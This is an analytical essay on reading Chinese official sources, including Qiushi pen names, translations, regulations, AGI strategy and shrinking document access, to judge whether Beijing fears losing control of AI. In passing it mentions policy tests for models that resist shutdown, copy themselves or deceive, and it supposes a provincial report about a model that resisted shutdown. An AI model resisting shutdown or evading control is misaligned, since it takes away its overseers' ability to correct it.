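Qiushi is authoritative, but some of its articles are more authoritative than others. Manoj's *Deep Dive into Qiushi's Latest Edition* describes a 2026 issue that opened with an extract from Xi's January speech on future industries. In a commentary on the speech, the journal's editorial department called for guarding against "technology spinning out of control" while leaving room for innovation. Named individuals wrote other articles in the issue, including Zhang Jun, the Party secretary of a Beijing university, who sharply criticised Chinese research for neglecting basic science.

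An author can therefore publish a pointed personal opinion in Qiushi. The editorial department did not sign Qing Yuan's article, which appeared in November under the heading "Focus on AI". If it had, the outsider would have had reason to raise her likelihood ratio well above 2.

The byline on an article could be a clue. Party bodies often publish under pen names that look like real people's names. In *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*, Tsai and Kao describe a network of writing teams that publish the views of particular Party units this way, and they collect the names of more than 20 teams. Insiders recognise the unit behind the pen name, while outsiders assume that a journalist wrote the article.

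Many of the pen names sound like abbreviations. China Media Project's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022) explains that "Zhong Zuwen", the name on a People's Daily commentary about new Party regulations that June, sounds like an abbreviation of "article of the Central Organization Department", the body that manages officials' careers. The Diplomat's *Pseudonyms with Chinese Characteristics* (2017) gives another example, "Ren Zhongping", which sounds like a shortened form of "important commentary from the People's Daily".

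Gitter and Fang (2018) conclude in *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names* that commentary under these pen names accurately conveys official views. They think the Party has used the system since the mid-1990s to get around growing resistance to propaganda among both the public and Party members. An article that seems to come from a person may persuade people who would skip one from a department.

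The sentence would be much stronger evidence if Qing Yuan were a known code for a central Party body, but the name has no known decoding. It would be easy to invent a false one, just as someone could misread "Zhong Yan" as "words from the centre" because *zhong* can mean "centre". The Zhong in that name is an ordinary surname, written with a different character from the one for "centre". Even a correct decoding of Qing Yuan might identify only one department, whose view need not be the Politburo's.

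Qing Yuan could be a writing team with instructions from above, a group of the journal's editors, or a scholar using a pseudonym. The outsider's figures of 0.5 and 0.25 are averages over these possibilities and would change if someone identified the author.

### New wording and earlier drafts

A set phrase is most informative when it first appears in a high-ranking text, as Xi's "inherent and secondary risks" did in July 2026. Outsiders can infer little from Qing Yuan's use of the phrase four months later, except that Qing Yuan had read the speech.

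Xi's speech did not contain the words about human survival. But a similar warning had already appeared in a less authoritative place, an expert commentary on the regulator's website, so an idea from technical experts has now reached Qiushi, the Party's leading journal. This makes it less likely that the view is peculiar to Qing Yuan. The same words in a People's Daily "commentator" article or a Central Committee decision would be much stronger evidence than another Qiushi article.

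Drafts can show which words officials argued about. *China x AI Reference list*, a guide to the field by Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), points to a comparison of the draft and final versions of China's 2023 rules on generative AI. It also lists successive versions of a proposed AI law, but scholars wrote those on their own initiative, and the government had no plan to draft such a law in 2025. A clause on loss of control in one of them would therefore not be government policy, though it might still show what advisers were recommending.

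No draft of Qing Yuan's article is public. If a draft surfaced that said AI threatened only "social order", and the editors had changed this to "human survival", outsiders would know that someone besides the author wanted the stronger warning. If the draft instead said that AI "will" threaten survival, and an editor had softened this to "may even", they would know that the author was more worried than the editors were willing to say in print.

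### Chinese originals and English versions

Official English translations can differ from the Chinese in ways that matter. In a 2022 study, Sabine Mokry compared Chinese foreign policy statements from 2013 to 2019 with their official translations and sorted the discrepancies into minor differences, differences in degree, and substantive differences. China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?* summarises her study for a wider audience.

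Her categories are easy to apply to AI. If a translator turned "may even threaten human survival" into "could threaten human survival", the difference would be minor. "Will threaten" would be a difference in degree, because it would make the author sound much more certain. Translating *anquan* as "security" in a passage about machines that disobey could change the substance, because an English reader might think of hackers.

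Bell (2022) finds that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English translations vary in quality and may sometimes give readers a different message from the Chinese, usually by accident but perhaps occasionally on purpose. If the English is milder, an outsider who wants to know what officials tell each other should rely on the Chinese. The English version still shows what Beijing is willing to tell foreigners.

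Foreign translators also make choices that affect policy. CSIS's *Translation Matters* examines a 2020 paper by the US State Department's policy planning staff on the challenge from China. One of that paper's conclusions depended heavily on a particular translation of a few terms in a 2013 Chinese text. *Translation Matters* recommends that governments routinely consult experts about such translations before drawing conclusions from them.

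Machine translation has made Chinese documents much easier to read, but as Wagner and colleagues point out, readers can't learn from it why an official chose one word over another, which may depend on what the term means in Party ideology. A program might translate "inherent and secondary risks" perfectly without revealing that Xi had only recently begun to use the phrase about AI.

### Competing readings of the Qiushi sentence

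Matt Sheehan considers the sentence the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The blogger jacquesthibs reports this judgement in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), along with a more cautious one, that the sentence may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. He also notes that the journal article doesn't call for slowing down.

These readings are compatible, because a sentence can be the strongest so far and still be only the journal's opinion. The disagreement is about how likely such a sentence would be to appear if the leadership were unconcerned. That probability is low if editors would need approval from above to print it, and higher if they have a lot of freedom on unsettled questions. The table shows how much this matters, again using invented numbers, since neither Sheehan nor jacquesthibs gave any.

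| Assumption about the sentence | Chance if H is true | Chance if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors would need approval from above | 0.4 | 0.08 | 5 | 68% |
| The source of the sentence is uncertain, as in the worked example | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 46% |
| The journal was giving its own view | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 35% |
| Any article calling for global rules would include such a warning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 30% |

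The last assumption is hard to defend. Party journals had called for global AI rules for years without warning of human extinction, so the warning wasn't a standard part of the argument. The first also seems too strong, because Qiushi prints personal opinions and Xi had already mentioned loss of control in public. An editor in November 2026 was taking less of a risk than one in 2024 would have been. A ratio between 1.25 and 3 seems reasonable, which would put the outsider's estimate between about 35% and 56%.

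The dispute over how to translate *zhineng baofa* hardly changes the evidence for H. Jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take it as an "intelligence burst", which could simply mean the current rapid progress in AI, rather than an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself. On either translation, the text's author says that AI may develop goals that humans did not expect and may threaten their survival. The translation would matter much more for judging whether Chinese leaders expect AI to improve itself without human help, because only "intelligence explosion" bears on that.

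The lack of a call for a slowdown is also weak evidence against H. Two months earlier, Beijing had rejected an American appeal to slow down, and a worried leadership might still think that stopping alone would be useless or dangerous. The omission would be better evidence against the hypothesis that the leadership is worried enough to give something up.

### From a plan for emergencies to rules for companies

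In September 2026 The Straits Times reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that alarmed American researchers. "Preparing" can mean as little as adding a phrase to a plan or as much as giving an inspector the power to stop a release, and these are very different as evidence.

In February 2025 the Chinese government released a new National Emergency Response Plan, which listed AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as subjects for "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI, by which they mean harm on the scale of a major natural disaster.

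Reading the plan's list as official acceptance that AI could cause a catastrophe goes further than the list does. The list also includes network data security, and few people expect a data breach to kill thousands. "AI security incidents" could include deepfakes that start a panic, or a software failure in a power grid. A government that had never considered loss of control might easily have added AI to its list in 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek became famous. Zhang and colleagues also want China to adopt stronger rules on catastrophic risk, so it helps their case if the authorities already accept the premise. But the plan gives tasks to Chinese officials and was not written to impress foreigners. As evidence that the government has considered loss of control, it deserves a likelihood ratio slightly above 1.

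TC260 has since described what an AI emergency would involve. Its guide for providers of generative AI, which it drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025, divides the response into preparation, monitoring, rescue and recovery, and sets four levels of severity. It covers cyberattacks that use AI and hidden backdoors in models, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. But the guide is voluntary. It also takes its ten categories of incident from a 2023 standard, so the committee apparently didn't think AI needed a new category for systems that escape their operators' control.

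The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are closer to daily practice. Officials want developers to detect and block improper behaviour, and users to keep the final say. Zhong Yan, in a July commentary, similarly wanted clear limits on what agents may decide, traceable records of their actions, and warnings of possible risks. These measures would help if an agent tried to escape its operator, but they would help just as much if it bought the wrong airline tickets, so a government that cared only about consumers and fraud would also have good reason to adopt them. Also in July, the Cyberspace Administration published an initiative on governing agents worldwide, with a section on respecting different models of governance, as Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum. The initiative was aimed largely at other countries, so it is even weaker evidence.

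China has binding rules on AI, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are mainly about content and security, not catastrophes. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative model that could influence opinion have had to register it and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, they must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", doesn't discriminate and respects people's rights, among other things. A national standard of April 2025 turns these aims into tests covering 31 kinds of risk, from political content to unreliable service.

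The Chinese state already has a procedure for keeping a model off the market, and it uses that procedure for the risks it clearly cares about. The most informative comparison available is probably between how it treats those risks and how it treats the risk of losing control of a model. Officials could test whether a model resists shutdown or copies itself as part of an assessment that companies already have to pass, so they would not need a new institution. In June 2026 Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that regulators require tests for catastrophic risk and that companies adopt frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if a model becomes capable of particular kinds of harm. California has required large developers to publish something similar since January 2026, including how they would deal with models that might evade control.

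Five more Chinese companies signed an updated set of voluntary safety commitments in July 2025, which asked them to assess how people might abuse advanced systems in high-risk fields. A company that broke these commitments would face embarrassment at worst, unless the regulator intervened.

Sun, Chang and colleagues offer a useful way to grade this wording in *CAPC-CG* (2026). They sorted the text of 337,038 Chinese laws, regulations and ministerial rules, issued between 1949 and 2023, by the type of instruction each paragraph gives. A paragraph might forbid an action, permit it, demand it urgently, encourage officials to adapt a policy to local conditions, or leave them to guess what is allowed. Three trained readers agreed closely on how to label a sample, and a language model then labeled the rest.

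The Qiushi sentence would be neutral under this scheme, because it calls for "attention and vigilance" without requiring any specific action, which leaves officials to decide what vigilance means. "No company may release a model that has failed a shutdown test" would be a prohibition, and a local regulator would know how to apply it. An outsider looking for a change in Chinese policy should give more weight to a move from vague language to a prohibition than to more alarming wording.

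Budgets could be equally revealing, but Wagner and colleagues know of no systematic study of Chinese spending on AI safety. They give one example from 2023, when the National Natural Science Foundation of China proposed to fund six AI projects at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each. Two of the six subjects applicants could choose from were directly relevant to safety. For comparison, outside estimates put each of the state's 16 scientific "mega-projects", one of which is on AI, at around 50 billion yuan. Wagner and colleagues warn that the foundation's programme was tiny and that companies probably spend more, so the comparison doesn't show that China spends almost nothing on safety. It does show how little money can be involved when officials announce that the state is "encouraging safety research".

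### Actions that would be costly signals

The table lists several actions that leaders would have little reason to take if they weren't worried, along with the other motives outsiders would have to rule out.

| Action | What Beijing would give up | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a leading model because it resisted shutdown in a test | Time in the race with American companies | Punishing the company for something else |
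| Requiring all leading developers to pass tests for self-replication and deception | Speed, and some companies' goodwill | Matching foreign rules so that Chinese models can be sold abroad |
| Restricting the free release of the strongest models | Foreign users, and influence in developing countries | Keeping Chinese technology from competitors |
| Limiting how much computing power a company may use for self-improving AI | Possible breakthroughs | Saving scarce chips for other uses |
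| Paying for a large research programme on controlling AI | Money for other AI projects | Helping a favoured laboratory or region |

The restriction on free release may be the first of these that outsiders have to interpret. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati mentions reports that Beijing might limit access to Chinese open-source models. She finds it unclear whether officials are worried about what the models might do or about losing valuable know-how. If officials let Chinese companies use a model freely but kept it from foreigners, worry about losing know-how would be more likely. If they also stopped Chinese companies from using it, fear of the model itself would be much more plausible.

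Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted that Xi's speech would lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and to stricter rules on what companies could release. Xiaomeng Lu observed in the same forum that China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models and concentrated on how people use them. If that remains true at the end of 2027, outsiders should lower their estimate somewhat, because a worried leadership would have had more than a year to act. They shouldn't lower it to zero, because governments everywhere are slow to regulate dangers that they sincerely believe in.

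### Does "AI Plus" show that Beijing wants AGI?

Before reading any warning, an outsider should base her estimate partly on what she thinks China is trying to build. A leadership that expects AI to remain a useful industrial tool has less reason to fear losing control of it than one trying to create artificial general intelligence (AGI). Specialists reading the same documents disagree about which of these describes Beijing.

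The main text is the State Council's "AI Plus" policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). In it, the State Council sets adoption targets for 2027 and 2030, wants AI to enter six fields, including science, industry and public governance, and expects China to be an "intelligent economy" and "smart society" by 2035. CSET, which translated the document, describes it as a policy to accelerate AI adoption in almost every part of society, but adds that it also supports research into various kinds of AI.

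*PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* says that most experts read the AI Plus policy as a plan for adoption, because its targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. Sheehan agrees in his interview with Thompson, pointing out that the policy is about AI "plus" something else, such as manufacturing or scientific research, though he also says that AI is now by far the technology the leaders care most about. The introduction to Di's *China's AI Strategy* contrasts America's pursuit of superintelligence with a more pragmatic leadership in Beijing, but it describes Xi's belief that AI can solve all of China's problems as somewhat messianic.

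Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, disagrees. He argues that the Party wants both to advance the technology and to spread it through the economy, and that each supports the other. Adoption brings in money and political support for breakthroughs, and the breakthroughs give China control over the technology it is adopting. He traces the goal from the national plan of 2017 through Xi's call in 2018 for scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones" to a series of local programmes. For example, the city of Beijing helped found an institute for general AI in 2020, and Shanghai issued a plan in April 2025 that divided the field into branches such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

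| Document | Read as evidence of seeking AGI | Read as evidence of wanting adoption |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | It made theories of "general" AI a research goal | This was one research topic in a much broader plan |
| Xi's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | He called for advances in basic theory and for China to win the advantage | He didn't mention AGI and also stressed industrial uses |
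| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | Officials promoted "general" large models | They meant models with many uses, as opposed to models for one industry |
| "AI Plus", August 2025 | Wide use of AI agents amounts to a target for applied AGI | The targets count devices and agents in use |

Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", as the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has pointed out. The first suggests a machine as capable as a human, while the second could describe any chatbot that writes both poems and computer code. Translators differ even when writing about the same person. Johnson uses "AGI" for the work of Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing institute. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025), CSET's translation of an interview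 with Zhu, uses "general-purpose AI".

In Zhu's case the stronger meaning is probably right, because his institute's task was to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human. At the industry ministry's meeting, however, officials spoke of "general large models and industry-specific large models", and the contrast shows that "general" meant "not limited to one industry". That wording doesn't support Johnson's conclusion from the meeting that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. He also cites the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty, as a sign of what the Party-state thinks, but a company's ambitions are weak evidence of the state's.

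One weakness of the adoption reading is that a government secretly determined to build AGI would still want factories and hospitals to use the AI it already had. If a plan to promote adoption is about as likely under either hypothesis, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and neither side should cite it with much confidence. Johnson's argument makes this problem worse for his side. If adoption and breakthroughs always support each other, a document about either one counts in his favour, and it is hard to see what document would count against him.

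Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in June 2025 that there was little evidence of China's leaders directing an AGI programme, but acknowledged that he couldn't see into the country's defence sector. A secret programme might leave few traces in published policy, but it would need many chips and engineers, which are harder to hide than documents.

The two sides may also picture AGI differently. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect general intelligence to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to imagine software that rapidly improves itself. If Qian is right, putting robots into factories could be both an adoption policy and a route to AGI. The Party's latest list of future industries fits this view, since it includes "embodied intelligence" (AI with a physical body) but does not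 list AGI by name.

Chinese companies seem more ambitious than official documents suggest. Martin Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier on this point, told Thompson that Moonshot and DeepSeek had both made AGI their goal. Jacquesthibs reports that another developer, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which could explain how a company can pursue AGI without seeming afraid of it. The state might share this outlook, or tolerate it because the companies' models are useful.

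The best way to tell the two hypotheses apart would be to watch who gets the chips. China has much less computing power than the United States, so officials can't satisfy everyone. If they took chips away from factories, hospitals and city governments to give one laboratory enough for an enormous training run, they would be putting a more capable model ahead of adoption. If they spread the chips widely and left DeepSeek to find its own, they would be putting adoption first. A target for what AI must be able to do by a certain year, such as carrying out AI research without human help, would also support Johnson's view, especially if officials' promotions depended on meeting it. Millions of fairly ordinary agents could meet all the targets in "AI Plus".

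## How narrowing access to Chinese documents changes the inference

In the worked example, the outsider could always tell whether the alarming sentence had appeared, because Qiushi is easy to read from abroad. Most Chinese documents are harder to access. The authorities never publish some of them, take others down later, and keep many on websites that don't load outside China. If she searches for mentions of loss of control in such documents and finds none, officials may have written nothing about it, or she may be unable to see what they wrote.

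### From opening up to closing down

Xi at first made the government more open, partly to fight corruption. In *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, Brussee and von Carnap (2024) found that the average delay before a State Council policy document went online fell from more than two years to 91 days during Xi's first full year in power. The statistics bureau also began publishing many more indicators.

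Even then the disclosure rules left large gaps. They exempt internal procedures and apply to government bodies but not Party bodies. The Cyberspace Administration counts as a Party body for this purpose, so China's main AI regulator can largely choose what to disclose.

By 2023 the historian Odd Arne Westad thought that insight into Beijing's decisions was harder to get than at any time in the previous 50 years. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) quotes this judgement but points out that conditions were far worse before that period. The American journalist Edgar Snow, whom Mao had given extraordinary access to the Party's inner circle, wrote in 1962 that the gaps in what foreigners knew seemed limitless.

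### Counting the missing documents

Chinese officials give their policy documents serial numbers, so if numbers 11 and 13 are online, number 12 presumably exists too. The gap in the numbering of Politburo study sessions revealed an unannounced session in the same way. Brussee used such gaps to estimate how much the government withholds in *Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy* (The China Quarterly, 2024). His programs collected about 310,000 documents from more than 80 official websites between 2021 and 2023.

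Gaps in the numbering can't reveal documents that come after the last visible number. Brussee estimated how many there are with a method that Allied statisticians used in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. If a researcher has found *k* documents and the highest number among them is *m*, the standard estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. The formula assumes that the run of unseen documents after *m* is about as long as the average gap between the visible ones. With 20 documents and a highest number of 39, the estimated total is about 40, so about half are public.

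Brussee found that the State Council published 88% of the documents in its highest-ranking series in 2018, but only 54.5% in 2022. Its General Office published 88% of the documents in its equivalent series in 2020 and 75% in 2022. In Henan, Shanghai, Hubei and Guangdong, publication rates for top-level documents fell in 2022 to their lowest in at least eight years, though these falls were small compared with the gains since 2008.

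The official wording changed later than the practice, so someone tracking only set phrases would have noticed the change late. Since 2014, nearly all high-level documents on disclosure had included two such phrases, one making transparency a basic principle of government and the other making disclosure the norm. The State Council removed both from its working rules in 2023, about five years after publication of its top documents peaked.

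Brussee identified missing documents through citations, since Chinese documents cite one another by title even when the cited document is secret. Words such as "opinions", "measures" and "plan" were typical of the titles of published documents, while "report", "request for approval" and "evaluation" were typical of missing ones. Transport, agriculture and pensions were relatively open subjects, unlike data, strategy, and science and technology. The best-known missing document is the national five-year plan for science, technology and innovation that began in 2021, whose existence local documents confirm.

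Chinese officials would be unlikely to publish a report evaluating the long-term risks of AI, because of both its type and its subject. Brussee doesn't give withholding rates for individual ministries, such as the industry ministry. But the science ministry's name was more common in the titles of missing documents.

Published documents can also disappear. Brussee tested more than 4,000 links to documents from 2021 and found that 80.2% still worked two years later. About 10% led to websites that wouldn't load, and 7.7% had broken when officials rebuilt a website. Officials had deliberately deleted only 1.9% of the documents. Some of these were out of date, but others had become embarrassing, such as local orders to blacklist people who missed COVID tests.

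Many scholars count Chinese policy documents to measure what the government cares about. Brussee warns that they may be measuring changes in publication instead, and that data from before 2008 are especially patchy. Using shares instead of raw counts helps only if the missing documents are a random sample. Suppose officials write 100 documents every year, ten of them about technology. One year they publish eight of the technology documents and 80 of the others. Some years later they publish only three of the technology documents and again 80 of the others. Technology's share of published documents falls from 9% to under 4%, although officials wrote just as many documents about it.

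Brussee recommends comparing only document types that officials publish consistently, such as regulations and plans, and choosing subjects and provinces with good coverage. He also wants researchers to combine counts with interviews or case studies, and to keep copies of documents outside China.

### Databases and the law on spying

In spring 2023, foreigners lost access to several commercial and academic databases within weeks. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese scholarship, closed its collections of theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data to subscribers abroad. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) illustrates the value of theses with a 2013 master's thesis from CNKI that was a crucial source for a paper by Indian scientists on the origins of COVID-19. Qichacha,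 a database of company ownership, began asking for a Chinese phone number. Its competitor Tianyancha became available only to users in mainland China, and foreigners reported losing access to Wind, a leading source of financial data.

The same spring, China revised its Counter-Espionage Law to cover all documents, data and materials related to national security, without defining national security. Victor Shih, a political scientist in San Diego, told The China Project that even reading publicly available information could now violate the law. That March, police in Beijing had already detained five employees of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies.

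Some of the databases reopened. CNKI restored the yearbooks and the census in March 2024 and the theses by April, according to *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (CDL, 2024), a notice from the University of California's digital library. The official review that caused the suspension never affected CNKI's journal articles, which much foreign research into Chinese military AI relies on. Qichacha later passed a security assessment and planned a version for overseas users.

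But other sources have closed. In May 2025, *How Bad Is China's Economy?* (Feng and Douglas 2025) reported that officials had stopped publishing hundreds of statistics, from land sales to soy sauce production. For *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (2026), Brussee tested all 13,508 official government websites in November 2025 from 14 places, including Shanghai for comparison. From Shanghai, 91% loaded, compared with about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan and fewer than half from everywhere else.

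Only about a tenth of the websites deliberately blocked foreigners. Most of the other failures were time-outs, which Brussee attributes mainly to poor connections between China's internet and the rest of the world. He found no sign of a single national plan. Inspectors can fail a local website for leaking secrets but don't test whether it loads abroad, so a cautious official has more reason to block foreigners than to let them in. Brussee acknowledges that this explanation is circumstantial. Some US government and military websites also block visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong.

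In June 2026 The Epoch Times reported that many people abroad couldn't open the website of the Central Party School, where specialists look for changes in official thinking. *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026) attributes this to deliberate blocking. The outlet is hostile to the Party, so its explanations should be treated with caution, but anyone outside China can test whether the website loads.

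### Did foreign research cause the restrictions?

In May 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks' studies of open Chinese sources had helped prompt the restrictions. According to Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*, one of the reports that had alarmed officials was "Silicon Twist", which CSET published in June 2022. The report used thousands of purchasing records to study how the Chinese military obtained American-designed chips for training AI, and it suggested how Washington could cut off the supply, which would have given officials in Beijing a clear reason to take such records offline.

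The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the think tanks couldn't confirm its account. In *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank the Journal named, said only that its work had "reportedly" provoked Beijing. CSET's spokeswoman told Bloomberg that CSET had no insight into what triggered the restrictions.

The timing suggests that "Silicon Twist" was at most one of several causes of the 2023 restrictions. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* notes that the Cyberspace Administration announced its review of CNKI in the same month that CSET published the report. That would have left officials little time to read it and respond. The regulator said it was concerned about personal information and sensitive scientific results, and new rules on sending data abroad took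 effect that September. Officials had also worried earlier about foreigners combining public data. In 2018 the state secrets administration's website carried an analysis warning that big data blurs the line between what is confidential and what isn't. The think tanks may have hastened the restrictions, but Beijing was already moving towards them.

Xinjiang provides better evidence that foreign research can cause a source to close. After foreign scholars used local population figures as possible evidence of human rights violations, at least three local governments there took down the reports containing those figures and later reposted them without the sensitive sections.

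The same thing could happen with AI. If a foreign researcher found a provincial report about a model that had resisted shutdown, and newspapers abroad quoted it, the next such report might never go online. Researchers could keep quiet about what they find, but then nobody would benefit from the source. Mark Witzke of the Rhodium Group, a research firm, told The China Project that researchers shouldn't hold back, since somebody will eventually use any open data. Publicity doesn't always close a source, either. CSET's researchers could still collect thousands of public military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, even though "Silicon Twist" had already used the same kind of record.

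### The youth unemployment figures

In August 2023, China's statistics bureau suspended its monthly youth unemployment figures after the rate had reached a record 21.3%. Brussee and von Carnap acknowledge that the bureau's way of measuring youth unemployment had serious problems. But they think politics also played a part, because the bureau stopped publishing the figures when they were at their worst and didn't say when they would return.

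When the bureau resumed publishing youth unemployment figures, it excluded students, according to CHOICE's *When the Evidence Base on China Becomes a Policy Risk*. The new measure may better reflect who needs a job, but comparing new figures with old ones can't show whether young people's prospects have improved.

Outsiders could infer something from the suspension itself because they had been expecting a figure that month. If the bureau skipped a month 2% of the time when unemployment was normal and 40% of the time when it was embarrassingly high, a missing figure would be 20 times as likely in a bad month as in a normal one.

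Assessments of long-term AI risk have no such timetable, so outsiders can't tell when one is missing. The closest thing to a scheduled assessment is TC260's annual AI Safety Governance Framework. If no new version appeared in September 2027, or if the new version dropped the section on loss of control, outsiders would have good reason to ask why.

### What missing texts do to the estimate

Suppose the outsider from the worked example is now looking in ministry documents for an alarming passage about loss of control. As before, she starts with a 30% estimate that the leadership is worried. She also still assumes that a ministry has a 50% chance of writing such a passage if the leadership is worried, and a 25% chance if the leadership isn't.

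First suppose that she loses access to a random 60% of the relevant documents. Her chance of seeing the passage falls from 50% to 20% if the leaders are worried, and from 25% to 10% if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is still 2, so finding the passage should raise her estimate to 46%, as before. But finding nothing is now weaker evidence that the leaders aren't worried. Among 1,000 possible Chinas, she finds nothing in 870, and the leaders are worried in 240 of those, so her estimate falls to about 28%, compared with 22% when she could see everything.

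Selective publication can weaken the inference more. Officials may treat an alarming document as a state secret if leaders are worried, but see it as harmless and leave it online if leaders aren't. Suppose such documents are visible 40% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. Her chance of seeing the passage is then 50% × 40% if leaders are worried and 25% × 80% if they aren't, which is 20% either way. The likelihood ratio is 1, so she learns nothing from finding the passage or from failing to find it.

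Selection can also work in the other direction. Worried leaders might want every official to read the warning, while unworried leaders might let editors bury it. The table includes this case.

| Alarming documents she can see | Estimate if she finds one | Estimate if she finds none |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 46% | 22% |
| 40%, at random | 46% | 28% |
| 40% if leaders are worried, 80% if they aren't | 30% | 30% |
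| 80% if leaders are worried, 40% if they aren't | 63% | 22% |

She doesn't know which row describes China. If she thought the last two rows equally likely, her likelihood ratio for a passage she found would return to 2. So being unsure about the direction of selection isn't enough reason for her to treat a visible text as worthless. For that, she needs a reason to think that officials hide alarming texts when they are worried.

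In January 2020, China's health commission marked its instructions on the new virus as not for disclosure because it was preparing for an epidemic. Emergency orders about AI might well be secret for the same reason, so not having seen any is only weak evidence that none exist. Speeches and articles in Party journals are written to be read, so narrower access hardly changes their value as evidence.

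Outsiders can also still learn from a lack of binding rules on loss of control, because companies have to be able to read the rules they must follow. If Chinese regulators required every developer to test whether its models resist shutdown, foreigners would probably find out, but they might not find out about a secret request to three companies.

The Lowy Institute's *Narrative trap* warns that people can treat silence from a government that rarely admits failure as proof of what they already believed. Someone convinced that Beijing is terrified of AI can explain the missing documents as secrecy, while someone convinced that it is indifferent can say there was nothing to write. Neither should become more confident because they haven't seen documents that they would have had little chance of seeing even if they existed.

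### Writing for foreign readers

When more documents are open, outsiders can check them against each other. If the leadership were seriously worried about AI, traces of that worry should appear outside speeches, in grant lists, tenders, student theses and local work plans. These documents are hard to fake in large numbers because thousands of people write them for their own purposes. Many of them are on the local websites and specialised databases that foreigners have had the most trouble opening.

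With fewer such documents, foreigners rely more on the same few prominent texts. Brussee and von Carnap expect this to strengthen extreme opinions, such as that China is about to collapse or take over the world. In 2023 Tessa Baker of CSET warned that people who lost access to Chinese data might exaggerate China's technical progress from hearsay.

But openness can also make a text less reliable, because authors who know that foreigners will read it may write for that audience. Alarming sentences about AI in Qiushi now get translated within days, so an editor might include one mainly for readers abroad.

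A warning on a website that foreigners can't open is less likely to be aimed at them. If the Central Party School published a lecture telling future governors that AI might escape human control, and a reader in Beijing sent a copy abroad, the lecture would deserve more weight than a similar one in English. Still, the lecturer might only be repeating the current party line, and the website might fail to load abroad because of a bad connection rather than a deliberate block.

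### Archives, translations and conversations

Researchers can guard against deletion by saving a copy of each document when it appears. They can then also compare versions, as in Xinjiang, where the missing sections showed what officials later regretted publishing. But archives don't help with the larger problem, which is documents that are never published. In Brussee's sample, deletions and rebuilt websites removed about a tenth of documents within two years, whereas the State Council never published nearly half of its top documents from 2022.

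Translation projects bring Chinese texts to many more readers, but translators tend to choose the striking ones. Their selections, like the collections of alarming quotations, can make concern look more common than it is. Translators could reduce this problem by listing the documents they read and decided not to translate.

Large document collections, such as Brussee's set of 310,000, help with this because a researcher can search every document and report how many don't mention the subject. But they contain only what officials released. Messingschlager, in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, proposes that scholars attach to their work a statement of the limits on their access. For a study of AI policy, this statement might list the ministries whose websites the author couldn't open.

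For research on AI policy, citations of unpublished documents may be the most useful remedy for narrowing access, because they can reveal the existence of documents that the government has chosen not to publish. If three provincial plans in 2027 cited a previously unknown State Council notice on "loss-of-control risks of frontier models", outsiders would learn the notice's title, its approximate date, and that provinces were expected to act on it, but not its contents. This method would also miss a memo to the Politburo, since provincial officials would have no reason to cite one in a plan.

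Interviews can fill some of the gaps in documents. Taylor Loeb, an analyst at Trivium China, told The China Project that online research will never match research on the ground. Foreign scholars reconstructed the founding of China's AI safety association partly from dozens of interviews; its website would hardly have been enough. But since the revision of the Counter-Espionage Law, a Chinese expert has more to fear from such a conversation than the foreigner does. Those who still agree to talk may have official permission or nothing sensitive to say, so interviews have a selection problem too. In June 2026 researchers met in Berlin to discuss how to do such work safely, and ChinaFile's *Secure Research on and in China* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations that October.

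Scientific cooperation is a less formal way to learn. A foreign scientist who works with a Chinese laboratory may notice which safety tests her colleagues take seriously long before anyone publishes the results. Wagner and Simon (2026) argue in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* that the steep decline in cooperation is cutting off America's view of the most advanced Chinese research.

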